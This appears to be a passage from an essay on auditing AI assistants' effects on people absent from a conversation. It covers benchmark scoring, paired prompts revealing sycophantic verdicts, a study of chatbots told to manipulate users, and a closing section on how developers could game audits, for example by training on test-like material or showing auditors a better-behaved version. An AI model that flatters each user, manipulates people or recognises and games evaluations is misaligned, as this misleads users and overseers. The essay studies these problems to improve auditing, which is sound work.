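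The first version of AnimalHarmBench could also reward overreach. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* explains that that version penalised replies that might help someone break the law, even to rescue an animal, but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. A model could therefore score well by refusing to answer.

The second version has only 26 questions, including the angler's question about whether fish feel pain. A judge model checks each reply against whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it acknowledges evidence that the animal can suffer, offers a less harmful alternative that costs little, or expresses uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56, though all three models are now old.

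A 2026 review tested whether these scores measure what they appear to. The reviewer told one copy of the model Qwen3-32B to be an "antispeciesist", someone who rejects discrimination by species, and another to be an orthodox follower of Descartes, who regarded animals as machines. The reviewer also trained a copy to lean slightly towards animals' interests.

| Version of the model | Average score |
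|---|---|
| Follower of Descartes | 0.56 |
| Unmodified | 0.79 |
| Trained to lean slightly towards animals | 0.82 |
| Antispeciesist | 0.84 |

The benchmark put the versions in the right order, but the distances between them are misleading. If 0.56 and 0.84 are the realistic extremes, the unmodified model is

(0.79 − 0.56) ÷ (0.84 − 0.56) ≈ 0.82

of the way to the top. Yet this model praised a user's pigskin jacket without a word about pigs. A developer can use the benchmark to see whether a change in training helped, but shouldn't read 0.79 as nearly harmless.

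The second version does little to test for overreach. One criterion rewards a model for mentioning large-scale harm to animals when the user hasn't brought it up, so a chicken recipe would score better with a remark about farming. In one question, an owner asks whether her caged bird is happy. A reply that kindly suggests more time outside the cage loses marks if it leaves out the evidence that birds can feel. The only check for excessive concern is whether a model shows concern for things that can't plausibly feel anything, and every model that Sentient Futures tested passed.

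Above all, grading the text of a reply shows whether it contains something that could influence a user, but doesn't test the user's attitude, the user's conduct or the harm itself. A judge model gives credit for a paragraph on pain in fish whether the angler would take it to heart, skip it or resent it. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, a few people wanted to stick to their plans out of spite after a blunt correction.

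### Telling the story from both sides

Paired prompts are nearly as easy to run, and the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer. The auditor sends the assistant two versions of a request that differ mainly in who is asking, and compares the replies.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask who behaved badly. In one version of a quarrel, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The model told each of them that they had done nothing wrong.

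A simple score for such a test is

consistency = quarrels in which the assistant blames the same person both times ÷ all quarrels

Suppose the two people in each of 100 quarrels separately ask an assistant who was at fault. The assistant blames the same person both times in 60 quarrels, clears whoever is asking in 30 and blames whoever is asking in 10. Its consistency is 0.60, but the auditor should report the 30 and the 10 separately, because clearing everyone who asks neglects the absent person and blaming everyone who asks is overreach. Klem and Peters counted only the quarrels in which the model cleared both people, so a model that blamed every user would have had a perfect result.

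They tested four models in spring 2026, both through the interface that programmers use and through the ordinary consumer apps.

| Model | Cleared both people, programmers' interface | Cleared both people, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Most audits use the programmers' interface because it is easier to automate. For three of these models, that would have made the problem look about half as large as it was for the public, and for DeepSeek, twice as large. Klem and Peters couldn't tell what caused the differences, though consumer apps often add hidden instructions about tone.

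Some inconsistency is only noise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 12.4% of models' verdicts changed when researchers altered how a story was told but kept the underlying conflict the same. If about 12% of pairs are inconsistent for this reason, and half of those favour the person asking, even a fair model would clear both people in about 6% of quarrels. That could explain half of Gemini's 11% but very little of ChatGPT's 45%. The noise may also favour one side. In a story about a girlfriend who drinks caffeinated tea although caffeine has made her anxious before, 24 of the 26 changed verdicts turned against the narrator. An auditor should therefore also tell the same side twice in different words and compare the result with that of switching sides.

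One-word verdicts need no interpretation. Klem and Peters also had GPT-4o grade longer replies for subtler flattery, such as accepting the user's description of events. It found this in 53% of a sample of replies, while two human annotators found it in 31% and 36%. GPT-4o's agreement with either annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.19 and 0.34 across three forms of flattery. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), who developed this way of grading, had reported at least 0.65 in *Social Sycophancy*. Their annotators knew the project and had discussed their disagreements in a trial round, which may have brought their ratings closer to the written criteria. An auditor who borrows a judge model should check it again on the replies being audited.

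The same method works for politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for persuasive essays supporting each party's health policy. A judge model rated whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic reported refusals separately because a model that refused both requests would treat the two sides equally while helping neither. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a judge sometimes missed a quiet refusal, passing a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked. A model that writes equally good speeches for and against the homeless shelter can still lean to one side when asked a neutral question about homelessness.

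Paired prompts can protect some strangers too. The father could ask how risky it is to delay his son's measles vaccination, and the baby's mother could ask how risky it is to sit beside an unvaccinated boy. The assistant should describe the danger of infection the same way to both. The method doesn't work for the fish, because no prompt can come from its side. It also doesn't show whether anyone believes the replies.

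### Experiments with people

An auditor needs participants to find out whether replies change anyone. In the evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues, people could act on what a chatbot had told them about policies, funds or food supplements. This evaluation is a useful model because it separates how a chatbot tries to influence people from the effect on them.

The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments for the person to examine. Manipulating someone always causes what they call process harm, because it is disrespectful even if it fails. It causes outcome harm only if it changes a belief or action to the person's disadvantage.

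The nine studies covered three topics in each of three countries, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Besides the cards and the chatbot told to use manipulative tactics, the studies tested a second chatbot that had the same hidden goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone.

A judge model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and made-up urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first chatbot's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two chatbots did not differ detectably in how much they changed people's policy views or related actions. An auditor who graded only the text would have correctly found that the first chatbot used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but would not have learned whether it influenced people more.

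Results from one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act on policy and health topics, but fewer became more certain of a view they already held.

This kind of experiment tests whether replies change attitudes and conduct, but not whether the conduct harms anyone else. The researchers count an outcome as harmful only if it goes against the interests of the person who was influenced. A landlord who turns away foreign applicants and fills the flat anyway has lost nothing, so her case wouldn't count.

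An auditor could fix this by changing the final task. Participants might divide a bonus between themselves and a relative they have just complained about, or decide whether to send that relative a friendly message. The audit would also need to test the ordinary assistant, because both of these chatbots had a hidden goal that a normal product shouldn't have.

### Reading real conversations

People in experiments know that researchers are watching, and they rarely bring up their worst quarrels. Records of ordinary use show what users actually ask. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 chatbot conversations that 110 adults had on the companion apps Character.AI and Replika and later donated to research.

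They listed 14 signs of emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm that might accompany it. One sign was letting the chatbot decide whether one's anger at a partner is justified. At least one of the 14 signs appeared in 63% of the conversations but in about 10% of the users' messages. The annotators found harm in 12 conversations, mostly distress or dependence in the user, and one case involved a divorce.

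Such a list can mislead an auditor who cares about non-users. After talking to a chatbot about her boyfriend's interests, one participant realised that she shouldn't have made fun of them and felt bad about it. Nguyen and colleagues describe her bad feelings as a harm that occurred alongside her reliance on the chatbot, but her boyfriend would probably call the conversation an improvement.

The researchers then had open models search for the 14 signs automatically. For 12 of them, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard, which combined how many real cases it caught with how many of its alarms were correct. No set-up met the standard for the other two, one of which was a user's remark that she no longer needs to talk to other people. That is probably the most important sign for her friends and family, but it occurred only five times, so there was little to test on.

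The good results also came from artificial test sets, in which one message in five contained the sign. Real signs can be far rarer. Users claimed that the chatbot alone could meet their needs in 16 of 12,726 messages. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

correct alarms ≈ 0.90 × 16 ≈ 14

false alarms ≈ 0.05 × 12,710 ≈ 636

Only about one in 45 of the detector's alarms would be correct on ordinary messages, compared with about four in five on the artificial test sets. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary messages, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the tests. Even so, a developer that interrupted users after every alarm would mostly interrupt people flagged by mistake.

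Nguyen and colleagues want more intrusive responses to require stronger evidence. A gentle question can require less evidence than locking an account or making a report to someone else. They also warn that searching intimate conversations for signs of risk can itself become surveillance, and that a company could use the results to keep people engaged.

The woman may have agreed to such a search, but her sister hasn't. A record that labels the sister a possible thief, on the word of someone angry with her, could harm her more than the reply did. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own machines and paraphrased every quotation. A developer could also keep only totals, such as the number of conversations about quarrels in which the assistant mentioned the other side.

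Even a perfect detector would find only what users choose to mention. Without random assignment, auditors also can't tell from the records whether the assistant caused a user's coldness or only heard about it.

### A study of pairs

An experiment with pairs of siblings, friends or flatmates could test the whole chain, because it would also measure someone who never used the assistant. The two people should be in regular contact and sometimes disagree. For eight weeks, one of them would take any disagreement between them to whatever chance had assigned:

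- the assistant as the company sells it
- the same assistant trained to follow the fair-answer rule
- a version that raises the other person's side in every reply about them
- no AI assistant

Knox and colleagues define harm relative to two baselines, which here are the group without an assistant and the group with the fairer one. The version that keeps raising the other side tests whether overreach helps the absent person or backfires.

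| Step in the chain | What the researchers would record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | flattery, pressure, fair mention of the other person | graders who don't know which version wrote it |
| Attitude | warmth towards the other person, view of who was at fault | the user, every week |
| Conduct | calls, visits, apologies, insults | both people, separately |
| Harm or benefit | whether the contact was welcome, how the relationship is going | the other person |

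The main result would be simple to calculate:

effect on non-users = average outcome for people whose partner had the sold version − average for people whose partner had the comparison version

A large enough difference would show that the assistant had an effect, even if nobody could identify the reply that caused it. Measurements of the intermediate steps would give weaker evidence about which steps led to the next and which did not.

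The study would have to keep each person's answers private from the other, so that a brother who dreads his sister's calls can say so without her finding out. The other person should not know which version the user has, but will know that a study is under way and may behave better because of it.

The researchers should leave out pairs in which one person seems to control or frighten the other, because a bad reply could put someone in danger. The study would then not cover cases like the woman whose husband times her shopping, so auditors would still need to test these with written stories and have specialists in domestic abuse assess the replies. The study would also be expensive, because detecting a small effect on the other person would take thousands of pairs.

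Studying harm to strangers requires different designs, because researchers can't recruit people like the baby in the waiting room in advance. To study discrimination in housing, they could send matched rental applications under different names to landlords who had used different versions of an assistant, and count the replies. To study vaccination, they could ask parents for permission to check their children's vaccination records, and use those to estimate infections.

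### Two error rates

An assistant that never mentions an absent person makes no needless remarks, and one that mentions them in every reply misses nobody. Either could look perfect in an audit that counted only one kind of error. An audit should therefore report both of these:

missed harms = cases that called for a response but got none ÷ all cases that called for one

needless interventions = cases that got a response without needing one ÷ all cases that didn't need one

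Suppose 100 of 1,000 invented conversations call for some mention of another person's interests. Assistant A mentions such interests in 60 of those 100, and does so needlessly in 18 of the other 900. Assistant B mentions them in 90 of the 100, and needlessly in 270 of the other 900.

| | Missed harms | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40% | 2% |
| Assistant B | 10% | 30% |

Compared with A, B catches 30 more cases and makes 252 more needless remarks, or about eight for each extra case. That may be a good trade if the cases involve violence and the remarks take one sentence, but it is a bad one if the cases involve missed birthday calls. A single combined score would hide this tradeoff, so an audit should also give separate results for serious and minor harms.

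Before seeing any replies, a panel could decide which conversations call for an intervention by asking what a competent and impartial adviser would mention. The panel should include people with different politics and people who have been in the absent person's position. Suggesting that a woman consider her controlling husband's feelings should count as a needless intervention, even if it sounds considerate. If the panel splits evenly, the auditor should report the disagreement and not count either answer as an error.

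### Who could run an audit, and how a developer could cheat

Outsiders can already grade replies and send paired prompts. Klem and Peters published a tool that enters prompts into the consumer apps automatically, although companies can block such tools. University researchers can also run experiments with volunteers, but only the developer can randomly assign versions of its product to millions of users or search all their conversations.

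The developer could reasonably supply the versions while an outside group recruits the pairs, publishes its analysis plan in advance and keeps the data. The developer shouldn't be able to stop publication. It may have little reason to agree to these terms unless customers or regulators demand them. Kaņepājs and Li report that campaigners got the welfare of non-humans into the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as a risk for developers to assess. There is no comparable campaign for people like the sister.

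A developer could get a good result without improving its assistant, for example by training on material that resembles the test. When the group Compassion in Machine Learning added 3,000 artificial documents to the training of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score on the second AnimalHarmBench rose from 0.56 to 0.72, from the lowest of the models tested to the highest. The model may have become more considerate, or it may have learned the phrases that judges reward, and the score doesn't show which. In the discussion of the benchmark, Sentient Futures reported that models score nearly 100% once they have seen the marking criteria.

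A developer could also give auditors a better-behaved version than the public gets, or train the assistant to recognise the format of a Reddit quarrel. It could pick a lenient judge. The AnimalHarmBench paper found that models tended to rate their own replies higher, and had to adjust for this. In an experiment with people, the developer could compare its product with an unusually flattering assistant, which would make almost any product look fair.

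Auditors can make cheating harder by keeping some questions secret, writing them the way ordinary users do, and sending them from consumer accounts at unannounced times. They should also occasionally check whether models with better text scores have better effects on people. If the angler treats his catch the same way after reading either of two replies, the higher-scoring reply is no better for the fish.

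Audits also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting replies, so they had to set their tool to select the old one. An eight-week study of pairs could easily end after most users have moved to another model. The developer would then have to repeat the quicker tests on the new model, and run the study again if the replies had changed much.
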